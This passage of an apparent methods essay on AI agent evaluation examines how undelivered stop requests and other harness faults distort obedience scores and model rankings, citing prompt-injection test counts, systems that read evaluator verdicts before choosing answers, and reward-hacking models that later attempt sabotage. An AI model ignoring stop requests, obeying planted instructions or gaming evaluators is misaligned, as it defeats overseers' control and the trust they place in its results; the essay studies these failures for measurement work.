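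#### The range without any assumption

Testers who don't know why triggers are missing can still calculate the lowest and highest that the failure rate could have been if every run had been triggered. The rate would be 4% (20/500) if the agent had obeyed the request in all 400 untriggered runs, and 84% (420/500) if it had ignored the request in all of them.

The width of this range, 80 percentage points, equals the share of untriggered runs, so more runs with the same trigger rate won't narrow it. The range also covers only these 500 runs and does not include sampling uncertainty. In the earlier example with no failures and 40 triggered runs, the range is 0% to 92%, which is much less reassuring than a bound of 0.6%.

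Knowing why the agent didn't receive the message does narrow the range. Suppose the testers learn from the logs that a network fault lost the message in 300 runs, at random, and that the agent finished too early in the other 100. They can drop the 300 and keep 200 runs. The agent ignored the request in 20 of these, and might have ignored it in up to 100 more if it had received it, so the range is now 10% to 60%. It is better to prevent the loss, for example by sending the message after the twentieth document instead of after ninety seconds, so that the agent's speed no longer affects whether it receives the message.

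### Two counting rules in EnvOS

In EnvOS, Kadu and colleagues used different rules for the insurance and clinic tasks. They counted an insurance run as a failure if the policy limit never changed. If the session never moved during a clinic run, they discarded the run and replaced it, with at most six replacements for each model and task.

In both tasks the agent's own request triggers the change, so an untriggered run can mean that the agent skipped the page with the old value or never reached the form. Suppose an agent triggers the change in six of ten runs and succeeds in three of those six. Its success rate is 30% under the insurance rule (3 out of 10) and about 50% under the clinic rule, if the replacement runs succeed at the same rate as the six.

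The insurance rule suits measuring how often an agent completes the task, since an agent that never reaches the form hasn't approved the insurance claim. The clinic rule is better suited to measuring what an agent does with outdated information, but it can hide how often the agent fails to get that far. The choice of rule didn't affect the insurance results for Opus and Sonnet, because the limit changed in every run in which it was supposed to.

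Exclusion rules changed Sonnet's result in the early clinic experiment. Sonnet succeeded in six of ten runs (60%), or six of seven (86%) counting only runs with an opened screenshot. A literal reading of the original rule would also exclude a run in which Sonnet never reached the review page, making the result six of six (100%). The rate rises because each stricter rule removes only failures.

The significance test does not detect this. It compares each run with a run on the same task without the extra information, and it ignores tasks where both runs had the same outcome. Sonnet had failed all ten tasks without the information, so the excluded failures did not affect the result, and p is 0.031 under all three rules. Kadu and colleagues point out that the matching p-values don't make up for the missing runs, which nobody replaced.

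### What a report should state

Readers can calculate most of these figures if a report gives the number of runs, the number of triggered runs, the number of events (here, ignored requests), and the reason for each exclusion. Percentages of all runs often don't provide enough information to do this.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 14,560 prompt-injection tests on an open-source agent framework in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*. Their rule-based scorer counted 5.6% of the attacks as full successes, 2.0% as partial successes and 68.4% as explicit refusals. In another 21.6%, the planted content reached the model but had no effect that the scorer counted. Reporting this last group separately is helpful, but the paper would also need to count the refusals that came after the model had read the planted content. Without that count, the rate of full success among exposed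 runs could be anywhere from close to 6%, if all the refusals came after exposure, to about 19%, if none did. The lower figure is more likely, because the users' requests were harmless and gave the model little else to refuse.

Different kinds of events also need separate counts, because a combined rate can hide large differences between them. Using a second scorer based on a language model, Ying and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 5.3% of runs overall. The rate was 35.7% for attacks meant only to make the agent output a certain text, and 2.5% for attacks meant to cause a sensitive action such as sending an email.

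For the stop-request test, with the causes as in the narrower range above, the whole account fits in a small table.

| Item | Runs |
|---|---|
| Planned | 500 |
| Excluded: network fault, message never sent | 300 |
| Not triggered: agent finished before the message | 100 |
| Undecidable from the records | 0 |
| Triggered | 100 |
| Requests ignored in triggered runs | 20 |
| Violations recorded in untriggered runs | 0 |

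A reader can use these numbers to calculate the 4%, the 20% and the range of 10% to 60%, and can reject that range if the network fault doesn't look random. The report should therefore include the evidence for each cause, such as the harness's error log, and state whether the testers set the exclusion rules before they saw the scores.

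## Why a ranking can survive when the absolute score does not

Readers often have only each model's percentage over all runs. If someone later discovers that the harness was dropping stop messages, the logs that would show how many were dropped may no longer exist. Without those logs, each percentage is wrong by an unknown amount as a measure of obedience. The order of the models may still be right, and under a certain condition it is guaranteed to be, apart from chance variation.

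### Equal losses for every model

A model's overall rate mixes its rate in triggered runs with whatever the scorer reports in the rest. Let t be the trigger rate, r_A and r_B the rates at which agents A and B ignore requests in triggered runs, and u the rate at which the scorer reports violations in untriggered runs. If t and u are the same for both agents, then

overall rate of A = t × r_A + (1 − t) × u

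overall rate of B = t × r_B + (1 − t) × u

Subtracting the second line from the first removes u:

difference in overall rates = t × (r_A − r_B)

As long as t is above zero, the agent with the higher rate in triggered runs also has the higher overall rate. This holds for every pair of agents, so ranking them by overall rate gives the same order, with each gap multiplied by t.

Suppose agent A ignores 60% of the stop requests it receives and agent B ignores 40%. If only 20% of each agent's runs include a stop request, and the scorer flags nothing in the rest, their overall rates are 12% and 8%. Both figures badly understate how often the agents ignore a request, but A still ranks as the less obedient agent.

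The ratio is also the same here, since A's rate is one and a half times B's by either measure. But the ratio shrinks if the scorer also flags some untriggered runs. If it wrongly flags 3% of them for both agents, the overall rates become 14.4% and 10.4%. The gap is still four points, but the ratio drops to about 1.4.

Whether two agents have equal trigger rates depends on why the triggers went missing. A network fault that drops four messages in five, whichever agent is running, affects A and B equally. But if a message is scheduled for ninety seconds into the run, a fast agent misses it more often, and with unequal trigger rates the order can reverse. Even equal trigger rates are not enough if the agents reach the trigger on different tasks. If A receives the message only on messy folders and B only on simple ones, the formula still preserves the order of the two triggered rates, but comparing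 them is no longer fair because they come from different kinds of task.

Testers can sometimes confirm the condition without records of individual runs. If the code shows that the harness chose at random, before the agent started, whether to send the message, then every agent had the same chance of receiving it. Testers also need to know that this chance was not zero, and a few surviving transcripts would be enough to show that.

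### What the lost triggers cost

Smaller gaps are harder to tell from chance. Researchers often want a gap to be at least two standard errors wide, where a standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves an estimate. If p_A and p_B are the overall rates and each model has n independent runs, the standard error of the gap is

√[(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / n]

With rates of 12% and 8%, the four-point gap equals two standard errors at 448 runs per model. If every run were triggered, the rates would be 60% and 40%, and 48 runs per model would be enough.

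| Trigger rate | Overall rates | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% and 40% | 48 |
| 50% | 30% and 20% | 148 |
| 20% | 12% and 8% | 448 |
| 5% | 3% and 2% | 1,948 |
| 1% | 0.6% and 0.4% | 9,948 |

At low trigger rates, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of runs needed. Testers who kept to 48 runs per model at a trigger rate of 20% would put A and B in the wrong order about one time in five and find them tied about one time in ten.

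Even the numbers in the table are modest. If the true gap is exactly two standard errors, about half of all experiments will measure a smaller one. To measure a gap of at least two standard errors in four experiments out of five, testers would need about twice as many runs.

False alarms in untriggered runs leave the gap unchanged but add variation, so even more runs are needed. With the scorer that wrongly flags 3% of untriggered runs, the number needed rises from 448 to about 541.

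If the logs show which runs were triggered, testers can use them to compare models with far fewer runs. They need 48 triggered runs per model, or about 240 runs of each model at a trigger rate of 20%. Comparing overall rates takes 448 because the number of messages that get through varies by chance. Without the logs, testers can't tell an agent that disobeyed more often from one that happened to receive more requests.

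### When no trigger occurred

If the trigger rate is zero, the formula leaves only u, and every agent usually scores zero on the stop-request test, so there is no ranking. But many tests award points for several things. Suppose the harness never sends the stop request, and the score includes how many documents each agent reformatted correctly. The test will then rank the agents, and the ranking may be valid for reformatting. It supports a claim about obedience only if separate evidence shows that agents that reformat well also stop when told to.

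*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found links of this kind between abilities in more than 4,000 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It compared six accounts of how results on the leaderboard's six benchmarks are related, and based its later analysis on one with a general factor that affects results on every benchmark and a further factor for each benchmark. It also found that the usual way of reporting scores understates how strongly the benchmarks are related. If one of these benchmarks had served another's questions by mistake, its ranking might therefore still have been roughly right for its own subject.

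The ranking survives only roughly, because Hardy and colleagues also found that gains from model size on one benchmark can come with worse results on another. About 9% of the variation relevant to ranking was associated with who had submitted the model, a label that combines differences in training, documentation and much else.

An agent trained to finish whatever it starts may reformat more documents and be less willing to stop, so the reformatting ranking could easily be the reverse of the ranking for obeying stop requests. Even the two sets of stop-request tests by Biyani and colleagues ranked Qwen and DeepSeek in opposite orders for compliance. To use the reformatting ranking, testers would need measurements of both behaviours in a group of similar agents. Repairing the harness and sending the message would usually be simpler.

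### Evidence from image recognition

If every model's score falls by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but real tests rarely meet this condition exactly. The best-known evidence that rankings tend to survive even when scores do not comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Throughout the 2010s, researchers compared image-recognition models by how many ImageNet test pictures they labelled correctly.

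*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* describes a replication in which researchers built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's summary in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026), models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their rankings remained intact.

A ranking can stay broadly intact even if some models change places. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) lists old and new ranks for several versions of the test set. In one version, which counts a model as right if the correct label is among its five guesses, nine of the thirteen best models moved, each by only one place. When two of these thirteen swapped places, their original scores had differed by at most 0.1 percentage points, less than the uncertainty in either score, so the original test had not reliably separated them.

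This replication changed very little besides the pictures. It kept the same classes, source and labelling procedure, and it tested the same models, all trained on the original ImageNet. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, went somewhat further by recreating the collection from web pictures selected by their captions. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on these. Shirali and Hardt attribute the drop to people having chosen ImageNet's pictures by looking at them, which favoured stereotyped and overly simple examples. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the ranking of the models again held up.

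#### A dataset built to be different

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) set out to change almost everything about ImageNet except its size. Their dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures in each, and shares no classes with ImageNet. They took the pictures from a huge web crawl and chose them by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, so nobody checked whether a picture showed what its label said.

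They then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on the new data. The designs ranged from AlexNet, which began the deep-learning boom in 2012, to ones from the 2020s. To avoid favouring the result they expected, they fixed in advance which settings they could tune and gave every design the same budget.

Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on the new data. The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on both. The relative improvements were also similar, with the best design about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on each dataset. Diluting every score equally, with nothing added, would also lower the scores and preserve their ratios, although here the cause was harder and noisier data.

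The choice of designs made this striking result easier to obtain. Salaudeen and Hardt chose the nine because each marked a notable step in the field, so their ImageNet scores are well spread out, with an average gap of 3.5 points between neighbours. A new dataset has to change the models' relative scores a lot to swap two that far apart. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against assuming that the robustness of rankings extends to other uses of benchmarks, such as producing valid scores of a model's capabilities.

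#### Why wrong labels can leave the order alone

*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes theoretical work on labelling errors that the finding led to. The work proved that noisy labels are not a problem for reliable benchmarking. When annotators are unreliable, it is even best to collect only one label per item, presumably because labelling a new item is more useful than relabelling an old one.

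A simple case shows why the order can survive. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a share e of the answer key is wrong at random. A model whose true accuracy is a will match the key when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × (1 − a) = e + (1 − 2e) × a

If 30% of the answer key is wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 66% and 62%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from ten points to four. The same arithmetic applies to lost triggers, and in both cases the errors must affect all models equally. A key with systematic mistakes would favour any model that makes the same mistakes.

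### Rankings that did not hold

Kovatchev and Lease (2024) found less stable rankings in *Benchmark Transparency*. They rescored 125 models on SQuAD, a reading test, and 10 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They sorted the items by six properties, including difficulty, length and disagreement among annotators, and divided each ordering into ten smaller tests. Across the tests sorted by difficulty, a model's score had a standard deviation of 12.5 points on SQuAD and 21 points on MNLI. Changing the mix of items also had a statistically significant effect on the rankings, beyond what random resampling would explain.

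The difference from ImageNot may be partly because the reading models scored so close together. All 125 scored between 77 and 92, so neighbours were about 0.12 points apart on average, and even small changes in score could reorder them.

A ranking that holds across benchmarks may also fail on practical tasks. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical image datasets, such as ones from wildlife cameras and satellites. On several of these, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better.

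Freiesleben and Zezulka explain what it takes to draw each kind of conclusion. They treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument whose readings support a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions. For a claim about image recognition in general, three steps have to hold:

- from the test pictures to other pictures of the same kind
- from this benchmark to other benchmarks
- from benchmarks to the task itself

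With ImageNet, the second step fails for absolute scores because they drop sharply when the data change even slightly. It largely holds for rankings, so Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend limiting the claim to rankings. The third step also has problems, because about 20% of the pictures have more than one plausible label, and when experts supplied all the plausible labels, the gains from one model to the next became smaller.

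Their second case shows the opposite pattern, in which the absolute result was solid but the ranking was fragile. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used a long-running survey of more than 4,200 families to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for grades was 0.19. When researchers redrew the test set from the same data, the winning model for grades changed more than half the time, but the finding that every model predicted poorly held up. A ranking is more reliable than the absolute scores only when the differences between models are large compared with the noise.

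### What a rank correlation can hide

Researchers usually summarise the agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the number of places a model moves and n is the number of models, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) tested how much model rankings change when questions are filed under the wrong subject. The paper introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks whose items a language model has labelled by subject. These labels match the reference labels about 87% of the time. The researchers deliberately mislabelled up to 30% of the items, either at random or in the pattern of the labeller's own mistakes, and ranked 15 models in each of six subjects before and after. At 30%, the average correlation between the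 old and new rankings was 0.956 for random errors and 0.960 for patterned ones.

A correlation that high still allows changes that would matter to anyone choosing a model. Suppose that among 15 models, first place swaps with second, third with fourth, and so on through thirteenth with fourteenth. Every model except the last is now in the wrong place, including the winner, and the correlation is 0.975. If instead the best model drops to fifth and the next four each move up one place, the correlation is 0.964.

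The correlation stays high because it mostly reflects pairs of models that were never likely to swap. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and the seven swaps reverse only seven of them. Squaring the distances also gives little weight to moves of a single place, which are the moves that dilution makes more likely. If a third agent, C, ignores 58% of stop requests, separating it from A takes about 4,800 runs per model when every run is triggered, and about 52,000 at a trigger rate of 20%. A test with 448 runs per model would usually rank A and C above B, but the order of A and C would be nearly random.

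Misfiling also did damage that the correlation does not measure. With the original labels, 29.5% of model pairs changed order between Science and Art & Sports, so the models had different strengths. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that reversals became less common as more items were misfiled, falling to 15.6–18.8% at the 30% level. These must be reversals between subjects, since misfiling would make changes from a subject's original order more common. Mixing the items made the subjects look more alike, so someone looking for the best model on art would have lost useful information, even though each subject's ranking still correlated closely with the original.

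### Decisions that need only an order

A ranking is enough when someone has to choose one of several otherwise equal models. If a company has already decided to use either A or B for its documents, and both cost the same and work equally well, the overall rates of 12% and 8% are enough to identify the right choice. A ranking can also show whether a change in training made an agent more obedient, if the new version reaches the trigger as often as the old one. It can also help a team with limited time decide which agent's transcripts to read first.

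The ranking has to come from tasks like the ones the model will do. With BenchHub, Qwen3-Next-80B ranked first on a general mix of English questions, but the smaller Qwen3-30B ranked first on a mix designed to resemble a legal chatbot's work.

A ranking can't establish that any of the agents is safe enough, because even the most obedient agent in a group may be far too disobedient to use. Suppose a company will release an agent only if it ignores fewer than 10% of stop requests. B would pass with its overall rate of 8%, although it ignores 40% of the requests it receives.

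Even a choice between two models can depend on the size of the gap between them. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a valid reading of a score does not by itself justify a decision. Among other conditions, they also require the decision rule to reflect what the outcomes are worth. Suppose a company sends 1,000 stop requests a year, each ignored request costs it £50, and B costs £5,000 a year more than A. Going by the overall rates, B would prevent 40 ignored requests, worth £2,000, so the company would buy A. In fact B would prevent 200, worth £10,000, making A the wrong choice even though the rates ranked the two agents correctly.

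## How a failed premise can reverse a ranking

If stop messages reach two agents in different shares of their runs, the test can rank the agents in the wrong order. Suppose agents A and B again ignore 60% and 40% of the stop requests they receive, but A now works fast and often finishes before the message is due, so only 30% of its runs receive one, compared with 60% of B's. If the scorer flags nothing in the other runs, the measured rates are 0.3 × 60% = 18% for A and 0.6 × 40% = 24% for B, so A looks safer even though it ignores a larger share of the requests it receives.

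The order reverses whenever the trigger rates differ by a larger factor than the rates of ignoring requests. Here B's trigger rate is twice A's, while A's rate of ignoring requests is only one and a half times B's. Running the test more often makes the wrong order look more certain. The six-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors with 500 runs per agent and about 4.7 with 2,000.

A fault can therefore reverse a ranking when its effect differs between models, even if it occurs equally often for each. The effect may depend on a model's speed or on some other characteristic.

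### A driving score that a blind policy could win

This happened in NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests driving software on recorded traffic scenes. The software proposes a path for the next few seconds, and NAVSIM simulates the car following it. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the current version takes a weighted average of progress, time to collision, lane keeping and comfort, then multiplies it by the results of four checks. The checks cover collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and obeying traffic lights, and failing any of them can reduce the whole score to zero. People often read a high score as evidence that the software responds to the traffic around it.

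Breaking a traffic rule isn't always bad driving. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a driver who enters the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. The scene's annotations can also be wrong. NAVSIM therefore applies the same checks to the recorded human drive as to the software. If the human scores zero on a check, the software gets full marks on it, as *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains. *WA-JEPA* (2026) adds that this adjustment applies only to the original scenes, not to the synthetic follow-up scenes in the benchmark's second stage.

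Forgiving the software is reasonable if the human's failures are real and excusable. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found a set-up in which nearly all of them were neither. Before simulating a path, NAVSIM discards the path's speeds and recalculates them from the positions. This calculation is unstable with certain versions of the numerical libraries. In one case it produced a starting speed of −491 metres per second instead of about 12.5. Across 32 scenes, paths planned to end about 20 metres away became simulated journeys with a median length of 32 km. The human drive went through the same calculation and also left the road, so NAVSIM did not penalise the software for leaving it.

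#### Four checks in order

Wei and colleagues first tested whether a driving policy that cannot detect other vehicles could outscore those that can. They wrote a policy called Ignore-All, which drives straight ahead and receives no information about the route or other vehicles. A second policy follows the route on a map but also receives no information about traffic. On the full test set of 12,146 scenes, both scored higher than the human recording and two planners that take other vehicles into account.

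| Driver | Score with the fault | Score without the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All (blind) | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Route follower (blind) | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Human recording | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 86.2 |

They then checked whether a simple bug had removed the other vehicles' positions from the scorer. The positions were there, since paths that stopped the car to avoid a collision scored better on the collision check. Ignore-All still led the human by 5.9 points when the other cars only repeated their recorded movements, so its win did not depend on other cars giving way to it.

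The third check was whether forgiveness had turned failures into passes. For Ignore-All, it did so in at least 99.9% of scenes for each of the road, direction and lane-keeping checks, but in only 2.4% for the collision check. Ignore-All's car strayed a median of 68 km from its planned path, compared with 7 km for the human and 4 km for PDM-Closed. It failed the collision check in 4.9% of scenes, compared with 10.7% for the human and 16.7% for PDM-Closed. The straying probably explains why the blind policy won, because a car has to come into conflict with a particular vehicle to fail the collision check, and this is less likely if the simulation has moved the car kilometres away.

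Finally, Wei and colleagues removed the shared failure by calculating the speeds of both the software and the human directly from their positions. Both blind policies then ranked at the bottom, as the last column of the table shows. With forgiveness turned off but the calculation still unstable, the human, PDM-Closed and Ignore-All all scored almost zero. The reversal therefore needed both the unstable calculation and the forgiveness rule.

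#### What the repair settled

Comparing how often the fault occurred would not have exposed the reversal, because the simulated car went far off course in 99.4% to 100% of scenes for each of the four drivers with published figures. The trigger rate was effectively close to zero for all four, so the score measured what happened in untriggered runs. Those runs differed between drivers, and the driver whose car went furthest off course scored best.

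Reweighting the score would not have corrected the ranking either. In 574 scenes with a vehicle close ahead, no weighting of the component scores put PDM-Closed more than 0.17 points ahead of Ignore-All.

The repair clearly separates the blind policies from the rest, but it doesn't settle which of the two planners is better. PDM-Closed leads DiffusionDrive by 86.2 to 85.3 when other cars react, but trails it by 86.1 to 92.3 when they repeat their recorded movements. The absolute scores also depend on which repair is used. On 450 scenes, Wei and colleagues tried two replacement calculations and newer libraries, all with forgiveness on. Ignore-All came last each time, but the human's score ranged from 62.8 to 98.8. Wei and colleagues sensibly don't present their repaired scores as a new leaderboard.

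It's unclear how many published NAVSIM results the fault affected, because researchers rarely report which numerical libraries they used. One published result was probably unaffected. When Wei and colleagues rescored its released output, they got the reported 41.7 with the newer libraries and 0.0 with the affected ones.

### Changing the scoring rules while the predictions stay fixed

A ranking can also depend on choices that are not faults. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses the term "evaluation contract" for five such choices: the scoring function, the version of the answer key, the threshold above which a prediction counts, the output format and the language of the prompt. The first three can be changed without running the model again, so Lu and colleagues kept each system's predictions fixed and changed one choice at a time.

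The main case is a task in which a system reads a document and lists the relations it states, such as where a person was born. Researchers often report how much better a system does on relations stated within one sentence than on those spread across several, and present a smaller gap as progress. Under the original answer key, one system's gap was larger than another's by 0.031 (95% interval 0.017 to 0.046). Under a revised key, which adds relations the first annotators missed, the difference was −0.005 (−0.019 to 0.009). The sign changed, but the second interval includes zero, so it is safer to say that a clear difference became a tie.

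In 57 checks on 21 pairs of systems, the order of the pair changed 13 times. Three changes came from the answer key and none from the scoring function. The other ten came from replacing each system's own rule for accepting predictions with a fixed threshold of 0.5, so they are better seen as one effect in ten pairs than as ten separate findings. The fixed threshold put one family of systems at a disadvantage, because they learn their own threshold in training. They lost 47 to 61 points of F1 (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100). A system designed for a fixed threshold did not have this problem.

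Lu and colleagues made similar changes in other tasks.

| Change | Effect on scores | Change in order |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected answer key, 45 relation-extraction systems | – | 88 of 990 pairs |
| Translation metric, BLEU to chrF, 16 systems | – | 3 of 120 pairs |
| Translation metric, BLEU to BERTScore, 16 systems | – | 10 of 120 pairs |
| Stricter tests for generated code, 3 models | 0.835 to 0.768 and 0.794 to 0.656 on two benchmarks | None |
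| Relevance grades reduced to yes or no, 5 search systems | Up by 0.137 to 0.158 | None |

In the first row, all 88 reversals were between systems that the test had not reliably separated. Lu and colleagues prove that a change that only renames the categories in an answer key has no effect on the usual accuracy measures.

#### When a gap is too wide to reverse

They also give a condition under which a change cannot reverse an order. Let d be the gap between two systems before the change, and let m_A and m_B be the distances their scores move. The order is safe if

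|d| > m_A + m_B

because the gap stays open even if the two scores move towards each other. Testers who have both systems' scores before and after the change can simply look at the order. The condition is more useful when they know only a limit on the movement. Suppose two agents have overall rates of 30% and 18%, and each missed the stop request in 5% of its runs. Had they received every request, each rate could have risen by at most five points, so the 12-point gap would have survived in these runs. The six-point gap between A and B has no such protection, because A missed the request in 70% of its runs and B in 40%.

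#### How well the audit detects planted faults

Lu and colleagues tested their audit software by planting five kinds of fault. Across 675 scenarios, it detected every fault and raised no false alarms on 330 legitimate variants. It identified the source of the fault in 98.19% of cases, below the 99% target they had set in advance. In a separate positive control, deleting 1% of the within-sentence predictions lowered the measured gap by 0.004, and a sham change altered no counts.

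These are good results, but the team designed the faults that its own software had to find, and EnvOS did worse on corrupted records from outside. The study's registration is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Lu and colleagues fixed the analysis plan in advance, but some of the data already existed, they logged 147 amendments, and they label all their checks for changes in ranking as exploratory. Many of the systems were retrained copies that scored somewhat below the published originals.

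### Faults that strike only some models

The clearest measurements of how test faults affect language models' scores and rankings come from cybersecurity. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used ten models to audit eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They found 15 failure modes, recurring features of a test that can change a score without any change in the model.

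| Stage | Failure modes | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Narrow coverage; wrong answer keys | Over 95% of questions of one broad type, in five benchmarks |
| Prompt | Placeholder that models misread; instructions that conflict with the question; template a model can't follow | 90.9 points below other models |
| Generation | Stop marker that ends the answer early; token limit too low; settings that differ from the paper's | 85.9 points |
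| Scoring | Extraction rules that disagree; unreadable answers left out of the total; metrics that run in opposite directions; sensitivity to prompting style | 99.8 points |
| Aggregation | Answers ranked by probability or read from text; different rules for credit; totals that count different questions | 90.5 points |

Several of the largest effects each involved only one model. One benchmark stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 begins with a passage of reasoning, so it stopped before answering and returned nothing. Correcting this raised its score by 85.9 points. Another benchmark allowed five tokens for each answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. Every request failed, but GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3% because the scorer found a few correct letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

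Gemma-4's score, by contrast, was too high. On one task, the scorer could parse only two of its 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the benchmark excluded the other 998, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting those 998 as wrong would have given it 0.2%, and after the repairs it scored 70.9%. Two correct answers out of two are consistent with a true accuracy as low as 22% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit), so the 100% was not good evidence of ability.

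#### The effect on the order

Berriche and colleagues then tested all ten models with one set of standard settings. Nine of them moved three or more places on at least one benchmark. The correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47 on one benchmark, 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the others. On the benchmark with the negative correlation, all four models specialised in cybersecurity fell three to seven places. Someone who chose a specialised model from the original ranking might therefore have done so mainly because of the test's settings.

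The tenth model, GPT-5.4, seems stable only because the comparison appears to use its repaired SecEval score for both the before and after rankings. The table of rank changes implies that it was first both times, but its original score of 0.3% would have put it last. With that original score, the correlation on SecEval would be about −0.5 instead of 0.03, so the published figure understates how much the repairs changed the ranking.

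The new order isn't necessarily the true one. Some of the standard settings have reasonable alternatives, and Berriche and colleagues ran each model only once. When they resampled the questions, every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. But they held the original ranking fixed, so this figure doesn't include the uncertainty in the old scores. The results show that the order depended heavily on the settings, but they are weaker evidence about which model is best.

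Models can also differ in how they use the scorer. In *AuditRepairBench*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ranked 60 systems that repair software, then changed only the evaluator. The typical system moved about three places, and seven systems moved into or out of the top three. Four of those seven had read the evaluator's output, such as its verdict or reasons, when choosing which repair to submit. Hiding that output during the choice reduced the shift in rank by 3.2 to 4.5 places for these four and by at most 1.1 for the other three. Checking trigger rates would not find this fault, because every system attempted the task.

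### Deciding whether to keep a ranking

Testers who find a fault don't have to discard every comparison. They can work through four steps, shown here for agents A and B.

1. **Compare the trigger rates.** If the scorer flags nothing in untriggered runs, the reported order is wrong when the trigger rates differ by a larger factor than the reported scores. B's trigger rate is 2 times A's and its score only 1.33 times A's, so the order is wrong. If the logs identify the triggered runs, testers can compare failure rates in those runs directly. Similar trigger rates are a good sign, but NAVSIM shows that they are not enough.

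2. **Add a blind baseline.** In the stop-request test, this can be the control script that ignores every message, and it should rank as the most disobedient agent. If it works so fast that only 15% of its runs are triggered, it will score 15% and look more obedient than A and B. That is enough to reject the ranking. A slower script with B's trigger rate would score 60% and rank last, as it should, while A and B remained in the wrong order. A blind baseline in last place therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the order is right.

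3. **Repair the test and rerun a sample.** Testers should choose the tasks before looking at the results and give every agent the same ones. Rescoring old transcripts is enough only if the fault was in the scorer, since they can't show how an agent would have answered a message it never received. In the cybersecurity audit, changes to how models generated answers disturbed the order more than changes to how the scorer read them on five of the eight benchmarks. The repaired test also needs its controls run again, because a repair can add a fault, as one of the seven recorded by Li and colleagues did.

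4. **Test each pair that matters.** Before the rerun, testers should write down which comparisons the decision depends on. They can then calculate the gap for each pair with its uncertainty.

The table shows invented results for four agents, with 100 triggered runs each after the repair.

| Pair | Faulty test | Repaired test | Gap, with 95% interval | Reported order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 18% and 24% | 58% and 41% | 17 points (3 to 31) | Reversed |
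| C and B | 30% and 24% | 45% and 41% | 4 points (−10 to 18) | Unresolved |
| D and B | 48% and 24% | 72% and 41% | 31 points (18 to 44) | Holds |

The testers can still say that D is less obedient than B, but not that A is more obedient. For C and B, they can run more tests or treat the two as tied. To summarise many pairs, they can use pairwise accuracy, which *EvalBuilder* (2026) defines as how often two tests agree about which of two models is better. High pairwise accuracy is little help to a company choosing between the two models whose order reversed.

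Treating pairs as tied too readily can also hide real differences. Lu and colleagues averaged three translation metrics and declared a tie whenever the interval for the difference included zero. On one set of German–English systems, these ties covered all 11 pairs whose order depended on the metric. But 37 of the 56 ties were between systems that at least one metric had separated clearly. If choosing the wrong agent would have serious consequences, it is probably better to do more runs than to accept the tie.

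The verdicts apply only to the agents in the sample. A new agent may work faster or format its answers differently, so testers should run it on the repaired test before ranking it.

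## Training runs in which the behaviour never occurs

If the stop message fails to arrive during an evaluation, the testers get a wrong score, but they can repair the harness and run the test again. Kadu and colleagues note that a change that silently fails to fire also produces a wrong reward. Developers who train on that reward end up with a different model from the one they think they have.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scorer gives each attempt a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. The adjustments depend only on what the model did in those attempts. Suppose developers train the document agent with a reward for correct formatting and a one-point penalty for any edit after a stop message. If the message never arrives, no attempt incurs the penalty, and raising it to a thousand points would change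 nothing. The training record shows no violations, so the agent looks as if it never needed correcting.

Rewarding other behaviour can still change how the agent responds to stop requests. An agent rewarded only for finished folders may become less willing to stop. Such side effects can extend well beyond the trained task. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia et al., 2026) describes experiments in which models that learned to exploit rewards in coding tasks went on to misbehave more broadly, including attempting sabotage.

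### Comparing several attempts at one task

A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. As He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, set it out, each attempt gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

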